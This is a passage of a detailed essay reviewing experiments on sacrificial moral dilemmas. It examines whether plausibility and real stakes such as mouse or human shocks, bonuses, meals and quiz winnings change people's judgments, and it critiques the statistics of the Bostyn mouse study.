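Carron, Blanc and Brigaud found a more limited effect in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* (2022). In their second experiment, 320 French undergraduates read about a hospital department head who could save five patients by taking oxygen or antibiotics from a sixth, who would die. The plausible versions stated a 100 per cent chance of success and explained why nobody could transfer the patients, share the supply or get more in time. The other versions left the outcome less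 certain and gave readers more room to imagine alternatives.

Participants answered two questions on a six-point scale, first how appropriate it would be to take the supplies and then whether they would take them. The average across both questions was 3.9 in the plausible versions and 3.5 in the others. Plausibility made people more willing to say they would take the supplies, but did not significantly change how appropriate they thought it was.

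That conflicts with the 2019 experiments, in which plausibility affected judgments of appropriateness. Carron and colleagues used only one basic dilemma, and might have found the same effect with a wider range of stories. Asking both questions in a row may also have encouraged participants to take the first as being about moral rules and the second as being about what the emergency required.

It was also hard to convince participants that the department head had no better alternative. Even in the plausible versions, they rated this only 3.1 out of 6 on average, compared with 4.9 for whether the plan would work. The longer explanation also repeatedly called the sacrifice the only solution, which participants may have taken as a hint about the expected answer, whether or not they believed the claim.

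### A familiar setting

A dilemma can resemble something in the news without the action it proposes being more likely to work. Carron and colleagues tested this in their first experiment, in January 2021, during the pandemic. They gave 140 people in France one of two hospital dilemmas. Half read about a new coronavirus and a shortage of oxygen, and half about contaminated water and a shortage of antibiotics. Both texts had the same trade-off and the same number of words.

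Participants rated the Covid version about a point higher out of 6 on whether such an event could happen, whether it had happened, and whether it reflected people's experience. Their moral answers did not differ significantly between the versions, and none of the three ratings predicted those answers. People who thought the plan would save the five gave slightly more utilitarian answers, but participants thought this outcome equally likely in both versions. With only 70 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the setting. However, the second experiment also compared the two settings and again found no difference in moral answers.

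These results count against Kneer and Hannikainen's view that realism made answers to their medical dilemmas more utilitarian than answers to their non-medical story, which was about ordering firefighters to abandon one person in a burning house to save five in another. Carron and colleagues point out that Kneer and Hannikainen never measured how realistic participants found the stories. When both versions took place in a hospital, the one that seemed more realistic did not produce more utilitarian answers, so what people expect of doctors may better explain the difference.

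The evidence doesn't rule out an effect of realism, however. Even the antibiotics version scored 4.4 out of 6 on whether it could happen, so the study compared a believable story with a very believable one. Participants were also living through a pandemic, with rationing in the news, which may have influenced how they read both versions. To test the original criticism of trolley problems, researchers would need an absurd hospital story as well as a realistic one.

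Some changes of setting affect the answers, perhaps by changing which rules people think apply. Carron and colleagues describe an experiment by Watkins and Laham in which people found it more acceptable to kill one person to save five in war than in peacetime. A reader could fully believe both stories and still judge them differently because she thinks soldiers may do things that civilians may not. Her wartime answer would not be a more accurate measure of her morality just because such choices are more common in war.

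### Dilemmas from history

Körner and Deutsch based a set of dilemmas on historical events, which allows a comparison across many stories. Their German-speaking participants found these dilemmas more realistic than the usual ones and spent longer on them per word (274 milliseconds against 250), which suggests greater engagement.

But their moral judgments did not differ significantly. On a seven-point scale, they rated the appropriateness of killing 4.0 on average in the historical killing dilemmas and 3.5 in the usual ones. The study compared 16 stories with 15, and ratings varied a lot from story to story, so it could easily have missed a real difference of half a point. Among the historical dilemmas, separating conjoined twins to save one of them averaged 5.5, while killing and eating a ship's boy in a lifeboat averaged 3.0, so a researcher who used only two or three stories from either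 set could get very different results depending on which ones they picked.

Participants found the historical stories more believable than the other set but almost equally arousing and unpleasant, so a difference in emotional weight does not seem to have hidden an effect of realism. Few participants can have been repeating a verdict they had learned in a history lesson. For most of the stories where the researchers asked, fewer than one in ten participants said they knew how the events had ended, although about one in five did for the decision to use the atom bomb.

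Across all 53 dilemmas, old and new, participants were more likely to approve of the suggested action when the story's options and consequences were more plausible (a correlation of 0.49). This appears to agree with the 2019 experiments, but the suggested action isn't always the utilitarian one. In 12 of the historical dilemmas, acting means following a moral norm. In one of these, the suggested action would save the kidnapped president of the German employers' organisation at the cost of more lives. Doubt about the plan might therefore make people prefer to do nothing, whichever principle supports acting. In the trolley problems, this would look the same as a preference for the deontological choice, because refusing to kill always means doing nothing. However, the suggested action was utilitarian in 41 of the 53 stories, so those stories may account for most of the correlation.

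Plausibility can't explain every difference between stories either. In the transplant case, one of the usual dilemmas, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Participants rated this case almost as plausible as the switch case (3.8 and 4.0 out of 7), but average approval was 1.6 for killing the patient and 4.0 for hitting the switch. People can object strongly to a surgeon killing a patient without doubting the story. Participants found the footbridge case much less plausible than either, at 2.6, yet they approved of the push more than of killing the patient.

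### Taking the story away

In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of context by removing it for half of their participants. They gave 334 French psychology students three dilemmas, including the footbridge case. Half read the usual story before each pair of questions, and the other half saw only the questions. In the footbridge case, the questions asked about pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five workmen. The full story added that there was no other way to save the workmen and that the stranger would die.

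The story did not change how appropriate participants thought the killing was, but it raised their willingness to do it by half a point on a six-point scale. They also rated the plan as slightly more plausible when they had read the story (3.3 against 3.0). The researchers estimate that the difference in plausibility explains about 0.08 points of the increase in willingness, or roughly a sixth. This estimate is uncertain because they measured plausibility after participants had answered the moral questions.

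Realism and emotion probably don't explain the rest. The story did not significantly change how realistic the dilemmas seemed. Participants reported more guilt and disgust after the task than before it, but the increase was about the same with and without the story. The full text may instead have drawn attention to the five lives by ending with the statement that they would be saved.

In the same group's hospital experiments, plausibility also changed what people said they would do but not their judgments. Carron and colleagues take this as evidence that people use different mental processes to answer the two questions, relying more on moral rules when they judge an action and more on expected results when they choose one.

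But the gap between judgment and choice went in opposite directions in the two papers. In the hospital dilemmas, people were more willing to take the supplies than to call taking them appropriate, while in the 2024 study they were less willing to kill than to call the killing appropriate. All three of the 2024 dilemmas involved physical contact or personal force, so participants may have accepted in principle a killing that they couldn't imagine carrying out themselves. In the hospital dilemmas, participants may have thought that someone in charge has to act even when the action feels wrong. If so, the role and the physical act in a story can affect the answer as much as its plausibility does, and a researcher who asks only whether an act is appropriate, or only whether participants would do it, could miss this.

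## The mouse experiment and the dispute over it

The plausibility experiments only compared answers on paper with each other, so they can't show whether any of them match what people do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared answers on paper with a choice about live mice. They concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas "has little predictive value for actual behavior". The British Psychological Society reported this under the headline *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour*.

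In 2019 the journal that had published the study printed four commentaries and a reply. One commentary, by Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), accepts the result but argues that predicting behavior is not the field's main task. The other three dispute the statistics, the use of deception or the study's claim to be first.

### Two cages and a countdown

The researchers used mice because human victims would have had to consent, unlike the people on the tracks in a trolley problem. In the first of two stages, 208 students at Ghent University in Belgium read ten sacrificial dilemmas online, most of them closer to the footbridge case than to the switch case. For each dilemma, they separately rated how appropriate it would be to cause the harm and to refuse, from 1 (absolutely inappropriate) to 5 (absolutely appropriate). These ratings gave each student a utilitarian score and a deontological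 score. The students also filled in questionnaires about their personality and empathy for animals.

One to two weeks later, the students came to the laboratory one at a time. An experimenter told each student that they would make a real ethical decision and could leave at any point with full course credit. The experimenter also said that the study was not about obedience, because many students know Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people obeyed orders to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks.

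Inside, the student saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The experimenter then started the timer and stood in the background. The experiment ended when the timer reached zero, and no mouse received a shock. Fifteen students never came to the laboratory and one left on seeing the equipment, so 192 students made the choice.

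Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas and then read a description of the laboratory scene, which ended with the question "Would you press the button?"

### More people pressed than said they would

In the laboratory, 16 per cent of students did nothing and let the five mice take the shock, compared with 34 per cent of those answering on paper who said they would do nothing. The utilitarian choice was therefore 18 percentage points more common in the laboratory, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, based on the published percentages and group sizes.

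The groups differed in more than whether the mice were real. Bostyn and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool of students but do not describe assigning them at random. The paper group answered straight after ten stories about killing people, while the laboratory group had at least a week to forget them. Students in the laboratory also had a countdown, a button in front of them and an experimenter in the room, all of which may have encouraged them to act. The laboratory group did act more often, but any of these differences could have contributed to that.

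Researchers have suggested several reasons why people might press the button more readily than they expect to. In the Association for Psychological Science's press release *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, Bostyn suggests that on paper people are free to pick the most socially acceptable option because they don't have to live with the result. He adds that students who had pressed the button often seemed apologetic afterwards. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford suggest that calm people misjudge how they will act when upset, and that they overestimate how bad an unpleasant feeling will be.

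Bostyn and colleagues also infer that the students who pressed the button did so out of "genuine concern for the greater good". Their reasons are that more people pressed when the mice were real and that psychopathic traits did not predict who pressed. This inference goes too far. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), a critique of the theory that emotion and reasoning compete in moral judgment, offers a simpler account. A change of circumstances can make people more willing to choose one option without changing how they reason. For example, a student who is torn between the two options may press because time is running out.

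Colman and colleagues object that this was not the first comparison of real and hypothetical trolley problems. They had published several in 2014 and 2015, with victims who stood to lose a meal or their winnings from a quiz. In the meal study, fewer people intervened for real than said they would, the opposite of the shift found with the mice. In their reply to the commentaries, Bostyn and Roets (2019) regret not citing this work but maintain that theirs was different because participants faced living victims who were about to be hurt. In the meal study, the researchers had donated the meals, so the children gained overall whatever anyone chose. This distinction is reasonable, but it also means that the shift found with the mice may not hold for other kinds of harm.

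### Whether the ten dilemmas predicted the choice

To test rank-order prediction, the researchers asked whether students with higher utilitarian scores were more likely to press the button. They reported the result as an odds ratio. The odds of pressing are the chance that a student presses divided by the chance that the student doesn't. In the laboratory 84 per cent pressed, so the odds were 84 to 16, or about 5.3 to 1. The odds ratio is the number by which those odds are multiplied when the score goes up by one unit. A ratio of 1 means that the score doesn't help predict who presses.

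If the unit is one point on the five-point scale, the laboratory odds ratio of 1.35 means that one extra point would raise the odds of pressing from 5.3 to 7.1, and the chance from 84 to about 88 per cent. For the dilemma on paper, the odds ratio was 2.14, so one extra point would raise the chance from 66 to about 81 per cent.

| | Real mice | Mice on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 192 | 83 |
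| Did nothing, or said they would | 16% | 34% |
| Odds ratio for the utilitarian score | 1.35 | 2.14 |
| p-value | .406 | .030 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the odds ratio | 0.7 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.3 |

The last row is approximated from the published odds ratios and test statistics. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below .05, so the scores significantly predicted the hypothetical choice but not the choice in the laboratory. Bostyn and colleagues took this as evidence that answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict other hypothetical answers but not real behaviour.

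But the interval for the real choice is wide enough to include both 1, meaning no association, and 2.14, the ratio found on paper. It is wide partly because only about 31 students did nothing, which leaves little variation for any score to predict, and partly because each student made the real choice only once. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, lists reliance on single observations as a major limitation of research on this question, because such measures contain a lot of error.

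The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favoured "no association" over "some association" by 5.61 to 1. How strongly this suggests that the scores don't predict the choice depends on what sizes of association the researchers considered likely beforehand. They put about half the probability on odds ratios above 6.8 or below 0.15. Few people would expect a questionnaire to predict a single choice that well. A modest association would fit the data at least as well as none, but it gets little weight in this comparison.

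The scores did predict how students felt about the real choice. Among those who pressed the button, students with higher utilitarian scores pressed it sooner. For each additional point of the score, students also reported 0.6 points less doubt about their decision and 0.7 points less discomfort, on a seven-point scale. So people who had been reluctant to sacrifice anyone in the dilemmas often pressed the button anyway, but felt worse about it. The ratings of doubt and discomfort are also questionnaire answers, but students gave them just after a real decision and at least a week after rating the dilemmas.

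### Did the students believe in the shocks?

A student who thought the machine was fake was not making a real choice. At the debriefing, students rated how sure they had been that there would be no shocks, from 0 to 100 per cent, and the average was 55.1 per cent. Bostyn and colleagues emphasise that only 12 of 198 students were completely certain, although they say that 192 completed the task. They add that only four of those 12 said they had not felt uncomfortable, and that average discomfort across all students was 5.3 out of 7.

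The average may overstate how suspicious students were at the time, because they gave the rating after the countdown had ended without a shock, when it is easy to feel that you knew all along. Still, if the typical student thought there was about an even chance that nothing would happen, it would be odd to call this a straightforwardly real choice.

This doubt would not change the choice of someone who cared only about the number of shocks. If there is a 45 per cent chance that the machine works, the expected number of shocks is 2.25 if she does nothing and 0.45 if she presses, so she should still press. But a student who objects to hurting the single mouse may find it easier to press if she half believes she won't hurt it. Suspicion could therefore account for some of the level shift. It could also weaken the link between the scores and the choice by leading reluctant students to press as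 willing ones do.

Bostyn and colleagues report that their results stayed the same when they excluded the most suspicious participants, and that the level of suspicion did not significantly affect any result. Excluding a dozen people does little to address an average of 55 per cent. The second check is more relevant, but because so few students did nothing, it would probably detect only a large effect.

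Colman and colleagues object to deception more generally. Experimental economists have prohibited it since the 1990s because their experiments only work if participants believe what they are told. Students also learn about deceptive experiments from each other and in class. Colman and colleagues cite a study in which deceived participants stayed suspicious for months, and they ask whether such experiments actually fool participants or whether experimenters only think they do.

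Bostyn and Roets reply that students' suspicion when choosing depends on how believable the setup is, so the students would have been just as suspicious if the machine had shocked the mice when the timer ran out. That is right about this experiment taken alone. But students may have been suspicious because they knew that psychologists often deceive people, and Bostyn and Roets accept that deception can make participants more distrustful in later research.

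### Comparing the two odds ratios

The most important objection came from Evans and Brandt (2019). Bostyn and colleagues had found a significant association in one group and a non-significant one in the other, and treated this as a difference between the groups. But a significant result and a non-significant result need not differ significantly from each other. If one coin lands heads 61 times in 100 tosses and another lands heads 55 times, the first result is significantly different from 50 and the second isn't, but this doesn't show that the coins are different.

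To find out whether the associations differ, we have to compare them directly. An approximate comparison needs only the published figures. Researchers work with the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, and dividing it by the published test statistic (z) gives its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty:

- With real mice, the log odds ratio is ln 1.35 = 0.30. The test statistic was 0.83, so the standard error is about 0.36.
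- On paper, the log odds ratio is ln 2.14 = 0.76. The test statistic was 2.17, so the standard error is about 0.35.

The difference is 0.46. Because the groups are separate, its standard error is the square root of 0.36² + 0.35², or about 0.50. The difference is not significant, because it would need to be about twice its standard error.

Evans and Brandt used the original data to fit both groups in one model. They estimated the difference at 0.48 with a standard error of 0.48 (p = .32), which is close to the approximation. On average across the two groups, students with higher utilitarian scores were significantly more likely to choose the button.

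Bostyn and Roets accept that nobody can infer a difference this way, but warn against concluding that the associations are the same. They imagine a company whose cancer drug shows no effect in a large trial. The company adds data from a small trial of radiotherapy, which does work. The combined data show an overall benefit and no significant difference between the treatments, yet the company would be wrong to announce that its drug works. The analogy is fair, because the average across both groups doesn't show that the scores predicted the real choice. But the company also couldn't announce that its drug works less well than radiotherapy, and the 2018 article made that kind of claim about real and hypothetical choices.

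### How much the study could have detected

Power is the chance that a study finds a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Evans and Brandt put the power to detect a medium-sized difference between the two associations at 46 per cent, and Bostyn and Roets call the test "dramatically underpowered". Based on the standard error of 0.48, the power to detect a difference as large as the one observed is only about 17 per cent. Researchers would need roughly eight times as many students, or more than 2,000, to raise it to the usual target of 80 per cent.

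In their reply, Bostyn and Roets defend their result for the real choice by arguing that this part of the study was large enough to have a 97 per cent chance of detecting an association as strong as the one on paper. The published results don't support that figure, because with a standard error of 0.36, the chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.14 is only about 56 per cent. Part of the discrepancy is probably due to units. The 97 per cent is about right if 2.14 is the odds ratio for a rise of one standard deviation in the score, but it seems to be the ratio for a rise of one point, and a standard deviation was only 0.7 points. The failure to find an association is therefore much weaker evidence than Bostyn and Roets suggest.

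Evans and Brandt calculated a Bayes factor of 3.47 in favour of no difference between the associations. Bostyn and Roets calculated one of 5.11 in favour of a positive difference, in which the scores predict the paper choice better than the real one. They concluded that a positive difference is about 1.5 times (5.11 divided by 3.47) more credible than no difference.

But these numbers are not on the same scale. The 3.47 compares a difference of exactly zero with all other possible differences, while the 5.11 appears to compare positive differences with negative ones. The 5.11 can't be the factor by which the data raised the probability of a positive difference, because that probability began at 50 per cent and could at most double. Odds of 5.11 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 84 per cent, so the data raised it by a factor of only 1.7. On a common scale, no difference is about twice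 as credible as a positive one, which reverses the conclusion in the reply. But this isn't good evidence for equality, because Evans and Brandt used the same broad range of expected effects as the original study.

### Subtracting one rating from the other

The commentary by Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene, who led the 2001 brain-imaging study, focuses on how to score the ten dilemmas. In most studies, participants rate only the proposed killing, presumably after weighing it against the alternative. In the mouse experiment, they rated killing and refusing separately. Suppose two students both give killing a 4, but one gives refusing a 4 and the other gives it a 1. They have the same utilitarian score, although only the second clearly prefers to kill. Plunkett and Greene therefore subtracted the deontological score from the utilitarian score and used the difference to predict who pressed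 the button.

The odds ratio for the real choice was 1.56, with a p-value of .077. That is above the usual threshold for significance, but the result would be significant (p = .038) in a one-tailed test, which counts only associations in the expected direction. The Bayes factor was 0.95, so the data favoured neither hypothesis. Plunkett and Greene also noted that the deontological score alone came close to significantly predicting the real choice (p = .081), which the 2018 article had reported in an endnote. They also argued more broadly that dilemmas are better suited to revealing the processes people share than the differences between them.

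Bostyn and Roets object that the difference score treats a student who rates both options highly the same as one who rates both low. It also assumes that the two ratings matter equally, although the utilitarian scores varied significantly more than the deontological ones. The original analysis already included both scores, so in their view subtracting one from the other adds nothing. They also point out that the deontological score did not predict the choice on paper, which makes its near-significant link with the real choice look like chance.

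The last point is good, but the claim that subtraction adds nothing is too strong. The original analysis tested each score while holding the other constant. If the choice depends on which option a student prefers, and by how much, a single test of that preference is more likely to detect the link. The difference between the scores is also a natural measure here, because the student in the laboratory had to choose one option or the other. But Plunkett and Greene chose their analysis after the data were public, and a p-value of .077 would be weak evidence even if they had planned it in advance. Their result does not establish that the scores and the real choice are related, though it is a good reason not to say that they are unrelated.

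### Which claims survive

None of the commentaries disputes that students pressed the button more often than the paper group predicted, but the lack of random assignment and the suspicion about the shocks make the cause of this level shift uncertain. The links between the utilitarian score and students' doubt and discomfort also hold up, and they count against Bostyn's statement in the press release that hypothetical judgment "appeared to be largely unrelated to real-life behavior".

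The study could not establish that dilemmas predict real choices less well than hypothetical ones. Bostyn and Roets concede this, but they still say that the dilemmas have little predictive value. The data are compatible with little or no predictive value, but also with a good deal of it. At the top of the approximate interval, a student who scored one point higher than another would have nearly three times the odds of pressing.

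The claim about personality has a similar problem. Students who enjoy hard thinking or have more psychopathic traits had higher utilitarian scores, but neither trait significantly predicted the real choice. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that such links may be a side effect of using hypothetical stories. But Evans and Brandt note that the paper group never filled in the personality questionnaires, so we can't check whether these traits would have predicted the choice on paper.

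Even a firm null result would have been hard to interpret, because the two stages differed in several ways. Most of the dilemmas involved killing people directly, while the real choice was whether to redirect a painful shock between mice. Colman and colleagues add that students judged what was appropriate in the dilemmas, while the laboratory stage measured what they did. Bostyn and colleagues respond to the first objection that the same dilemmas did predict hypothetical choices about the mice. But that reply depends on the dilemmas predicting hypothetical choices better than real ones, which Evans and Brandt showed to be unproven. A better test would use the same kind of victim and harm in both stages. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later pair of experiments in which people could receive genuine shocks, found that hypothetical answers moderately predicted real choices.

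## Real choices with human victims, money and virtual reality

Bostyn's group has since given participants a similar choice with human victims, who, unlike mice, can consent to an electric shock. Other researchers have put money or children's meals at stake. These harms are tiny compared with a death, but participants had reason to believe that their choices would affect real people.

### One person or two

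*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies with 794 participants in total. Each participant met three people with electrodes on their wrists, who were working with the researchers. Two of the three would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third.

Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Participants first answered several hypothetical dilemmas, including a trolley problem and a case in which a general could bomb a terrorist hideout but would also hit a kindergarten. Two weeks later they came to the laboratory. To spare the pair, a participant had to walk up to the third person and press a button on their shoulder. The participant then watched the shocks.

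This design avoids two problems with the mouse experiment. The victims were human, as in the dilemmas, and the shocks really happened. Participants may have doubted that the shocks were real before their first choice, but they made a second choice after seeing people in pain.

In the abstract, the researchers write that answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" behaviour. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his essay. Neither description comes with a number, but they may mean similar things. Psychologists often call a correlation of 0.1 small and one of 0.3 medium. Suppose 75 per cent of participants redirected the shock, and we split all the participants into a more utilitarian half and a less utilitarian half by their hypothetical answers. With a correlation of 0.3, about 88 per cent of the more utilitarian half and 62 per cent of the other half would redirect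 it. With a correlation of 0.1, about 79 and 71 per cent would. Even with the medium correlation, most of the less utilitarian half would make the utilitarian choice, so both "moderate" and "modest" could be fair descriptions.

*Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version with 438 participants, also compared people who had to act up close with those who could act from a distance. Distance had no significant effect on what they did. If the two groups were equal in size, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a gap of about 13 percentage points. The gap between the switch and footbridge cases in written dilemmas is usually much larger. The later study varied the gender of the people who might be shocked, which also had no significant effect.

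The difference between the switch and footbridge cases may still exist in real life. Pressing a button on someone's shoulder involves closeness and eye contact, but the participant is still redirecting a harm, as in the switch case, without having to shove anyone or use the third person's body to stop the current. The result suggests that distance alone matters little, at least when the harm is a brief shock.

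### Why a third of participants switched

After the first shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same people. In the 2024 version, 35 per cent changed their decision, as did about one third across both studies. Bostyn adds that a participant's first decision did not help predict the second.

About two thirds of participants chose the same way twice, but that could happen even if the first choice didn't help predict the second. If 77 per cent picked the more popular option in each round, and the two rounds were unrelated, the chance that someone's choices matched would be 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65 per cent.

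Most of those who switched did so to share out the pain. The number of shocks each person receives over the two rounds shows why this appealed to them:

| Choices over two rounds | Shocks to the single person | Shocks to each member of the pair | Total shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock the single person twice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shock the single person once and the pair once | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shock the pair twice | 0 | 2 | 4 |

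A participant who wants to spread the shocks equally should switch, whatever she chose first. If she began by shocking the single person, switching adds one shock to the total but leaves everyone with one. A researcher who saw only her second decision would record a deontological choice, even though she had been willing to harm the single person a few minutes earlier.

Participants gave other reasons that did not fit the usual labels well. Some thought pain is easier to bear in company. One explained that the single person was "already unlucky to be sitting alone", while the other two had each other. This participant cared about suffering, as a utilitarian would, but counted it differently from the researchers. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate. Some participants also gave the textbook reasons, that one person in pain is better than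 two or that they would not actively harm anyone.

These explanations support a complaint in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that researchers who classify "do something" as utilitarian and "do nothing" as deontological assume a theory about people's motives. People might leave the shock with the pair because they follow a rule against harming, hold a belief about shared pain or want to stay out of it. If written dilemmas measure only adherence to the rule, they will predict that motive better than they predict the choice.

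People may invent reasons after they have chosen. The switching is harder to dismiss, because it is behaviour and fits the pattern we would expect if people wanted to equalise burdens. But a trolley problem has no second round in which the burden could fall on someone else. Fairness over time may matter a great deal when a manager allocates night shifts and hardly at all in a single emergency. So the switching doesn't show that the original dilemmas misdescribe choices about death.

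### Bonuses on the tracks

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' pay. In this "Payoff-Trolley" game, 301 online participants saw pictures of money bags on a main track and a side track. Each bag stood for another participant's $1 bonus. Doing nothing would destroy the bags on the main track, and pulling a lever would destroy those on the side track instead. The 15 scenarios covered every combination of zero, one, three or five bags on each track, except two empty tracks.

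The choices had limited real consequences. Dickinson would pick one scenario and one group at random, and one group member's decision in that scenario would determine who lost a bonus. The person deciding could not lose her own. Each participant therefore knew that most of her 15 answers would not cost anyone money.

Four to five years earlier, the same people had answered six hypothetical trolley problems about deaths. Dickinson classified people as utilitarian in each test if they always chose the smaller loss when the losses on the tracks differed. Those who were utilitarian in the hypothetical problems were 13 percentage points more likely to be utilitarian with real bonuses, after adjusting for age, sex and several other characteristics. The published p-value implies an interval of roughly 4 to 22 points. The link is small but respectable, given the years between the tests and the difference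 between losing money and losing lives.

However, half of the 12 scenarios with unequal tracks had one empty track, so the trolley could be sent where there was nobody to sacrifice. In the six scenarios with bags on both tracks, the link fell to 7 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −2 to 16. Dickinson calls this marginally significant in a one-tailed test (p = .058), but it would not be significant in the more common two-tailed test.

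The result may be weak partly because the earlier questionnaire contained few sacrificial dilemmas, and one or two answers from years ago are a poor measure of a person's moral outlook. Of the six scenarios Dickinson lists, only one has people on both tracks in unequal numbers, two against one. Another scenario appears twice in the list, perhaps by mistake, so the questionnaire may have included a second dilemma of this kind.

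Another reason is that almost everyone made the same choices. The published percentages imply that 261 of the 301 participants always chose the smaller loss when both tracks had bags on them. Only 14 ever left the trolley on the track with more bags, even counting the scenarios with an empty side track. So at least 26 of the other 40 must have pulled the lever towards the larger number of bags at least once, which neither a utilitarian nor someone who refuses to cause harm would do.

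Those participants may have been careless, confused or spiteful. Carelessness would fit Dickinson's finding that people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to choose the smaller loss every time. Such tests use questions with a tempting wrong answer, so they reward people who stop to check. The link between past and present choices remained after Dickinson adjusted for these scores, so carelessness of this kind can't be the whole explanation. But the game may measure attention more than willingness to sacrifice one person for five.

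Dickinson also found that people who had committed an "immoral omission" on paper were 18 points more likely to commit one in the game. By this he means doing nothing when pulling the lever would have destroyed fewer bags. The label is unfortunate because it includes people who let five bags be destroyed rather than destroy one, which is the ordinary deontological choice. The estimate is also very uncertain, because the game had only 14 such participants.

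In Dickinson's earlier data, which came from answers on paper, people with higher reflection scores were less likely to count as utilitarian, but in the bonus game they were more likely to. The two classifications may not measure the same thing, even though they share a name.

### Money for yourself, pain for someone else

The largest gap between hypothetical and real choices comes from a study that set the chooser's own gain against another person's welfare, which is not a sacrificial dilemma. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) argue that this conflict is more common in everyday moral choices than one between a person's welfare and that of a larger group. Critics of hypothetical dilemmas can still draw on the experiment.

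Twenty participants each received a £20 note and made 20 decisions about shocks to another person. Each time, they could pay up to £1 to weaken the shock, and the full pound would prevent it. A random multiplier could raise whatever they had left to as much as £200. Before starting, they felt a mild version of the shock. After each decision, they watched a prerecorded video of the other person's hand, which they believed was live.

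These participants kept £12.52 on average. A separate group of 26 people, who read a short description and imagined taking part, kept only £1.53. The difference is about two standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Everyone in the real version kept some money, compared with 7 per cent of those who imagined it. When the researchers asked 88 other people to predict the result, 74 per cent wrongly expected participants to inflict less harm when the shocks were real.

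Disbelief is a less likely explanation here than in the mouse experiment. The researchers excluded four people who expressed serious doubts, and the rest averaged 1.85 on a scale from 1 (complete belief) to 8 (no belief). Those who believed most firmly kept about as much money as the others.

The paper version had a serious flaw, though. It asked whether participants would spend their £20 to prevent every shock or keep the money, which left no obvious way to say they would keep only £5. The published average and standard deviation are almost exactly what we would get if two of the 26 kept the whole £20 and the other 24 kept nothing, so people seem to have made one all-or-nothing choice. In the real version, participants could give up some money each time and keep the rest.

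This format probably exaggerates the gap but is unlikely to have created it. The participants who made real choices kept well over half their money on average, so if they had faced an all-or-nothing question and stuck to their preferences, many more than two would presumably have kept it all. FeldmanHall and colleagues also note that they recruited the groups differently, telling the real-choice group that the study was about economic decisions. In a second study, as they gave people more context for the hypothetical choice, the answers moved closer to real behaviour. Sparse vignettes may therefore predict behaviour poorly partly because they leave out context, which researchers can add without giving anyone real shocks.

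### Meals and quiz winnings

Gold, Colman and Pulford built trolley problems with small economic losses. In their 2014 paper, *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, participants in England read about children in a Ugandan orphanage, each of whom had a donation worth one meal. They then watched a ball roll across a screen towards photographs of five of the children, who would lose their meals if the ball hit the photographs. Participants had 11 seconds to click a switch and send the ball towards the photograph of a single child instead.

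Eighty per cent of the 45 British participants clicked the switch, compared with 49 per cent of the 61 Chinese participants. Among other foreign participants who were not native English speakers, 69 per cent clicked it, so living abroad or using a second language can't easily explain the low Chinese figure. The researchers suggest that a tradition of letting events run their course may be one reason.

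They then described the experiment in writing to 100 other people, each in their own language and without a time limit. Chinese participants were again less willing than British ones to intervene, in this scenario and in the others, including the standard one about a train. So answers to a vignette can predict which of two groups will act more often, even if they don't accurately predict how often. In this case, fewer people diverted the ball than said they would. The experiment's time limit may have contributed to the difference, because anyone still thinking after 11 seconds counted as having refused.

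For the quiz study in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) recruited 202 people, some as contestants and some as an audience. The quiz stopped once six contestants had earned enough points for a £10 prize. The experimenter was about to knock out five of them, but a participant could save the five by pressing a button that would knock out the sixth instead. The researchers carried out the decision of one participant, chosen at random.

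Of the 58 people who had the button, 78 per cent pressed it. Other participants judged what someone in that position should do, and among those who took a side, only 57 per cent thought the person should press. On average, both groups rated pressing as slightly wrong. These judgments would have been a misleading guide to what people did, even though the judges were in the same room and the money was real.

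The quiz also showed that a more believable story does not always better predict judgments about a real event. In an earlier online survey, the researchers had asked 1,215 people about a runaway train and a television game show. Respondents found the game show more believable. They thought a passenger on the train had more reason to intervene than a bystander, but a contestant in the game show had less reason to than a member of the audience. When the researchers staged the quiz, observers favoured intervention by a contestant, which matched the judgments about the train and not those about the game show.

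These differences are weak evidence. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance for the £10 game show on paper (p = .066) and narrowly reached significance in the laboratory (p = .046). Contestants and audience members with the button also pressed it equally often. The study gives some reason to doubt that a more believable vignette necessarily predicts real choices better, but it doesn't show that the outlandish one does.

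The later paper *Do as I Say, Don't Do as I Do* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2015) looked at how the harm comes about, which is the difference between the switch and footbridge cases. People's moral judgments differed between cases, but their decisions about real money did not. Similarly, acting up close or at a distance made no difference in the shock experiments. The losses were small in both. A participant may think one way of causing a loss is morally worse than another, but not so much worse that they would let five people lose £10 to avoid it.

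### Why virtual reality is not a real choice

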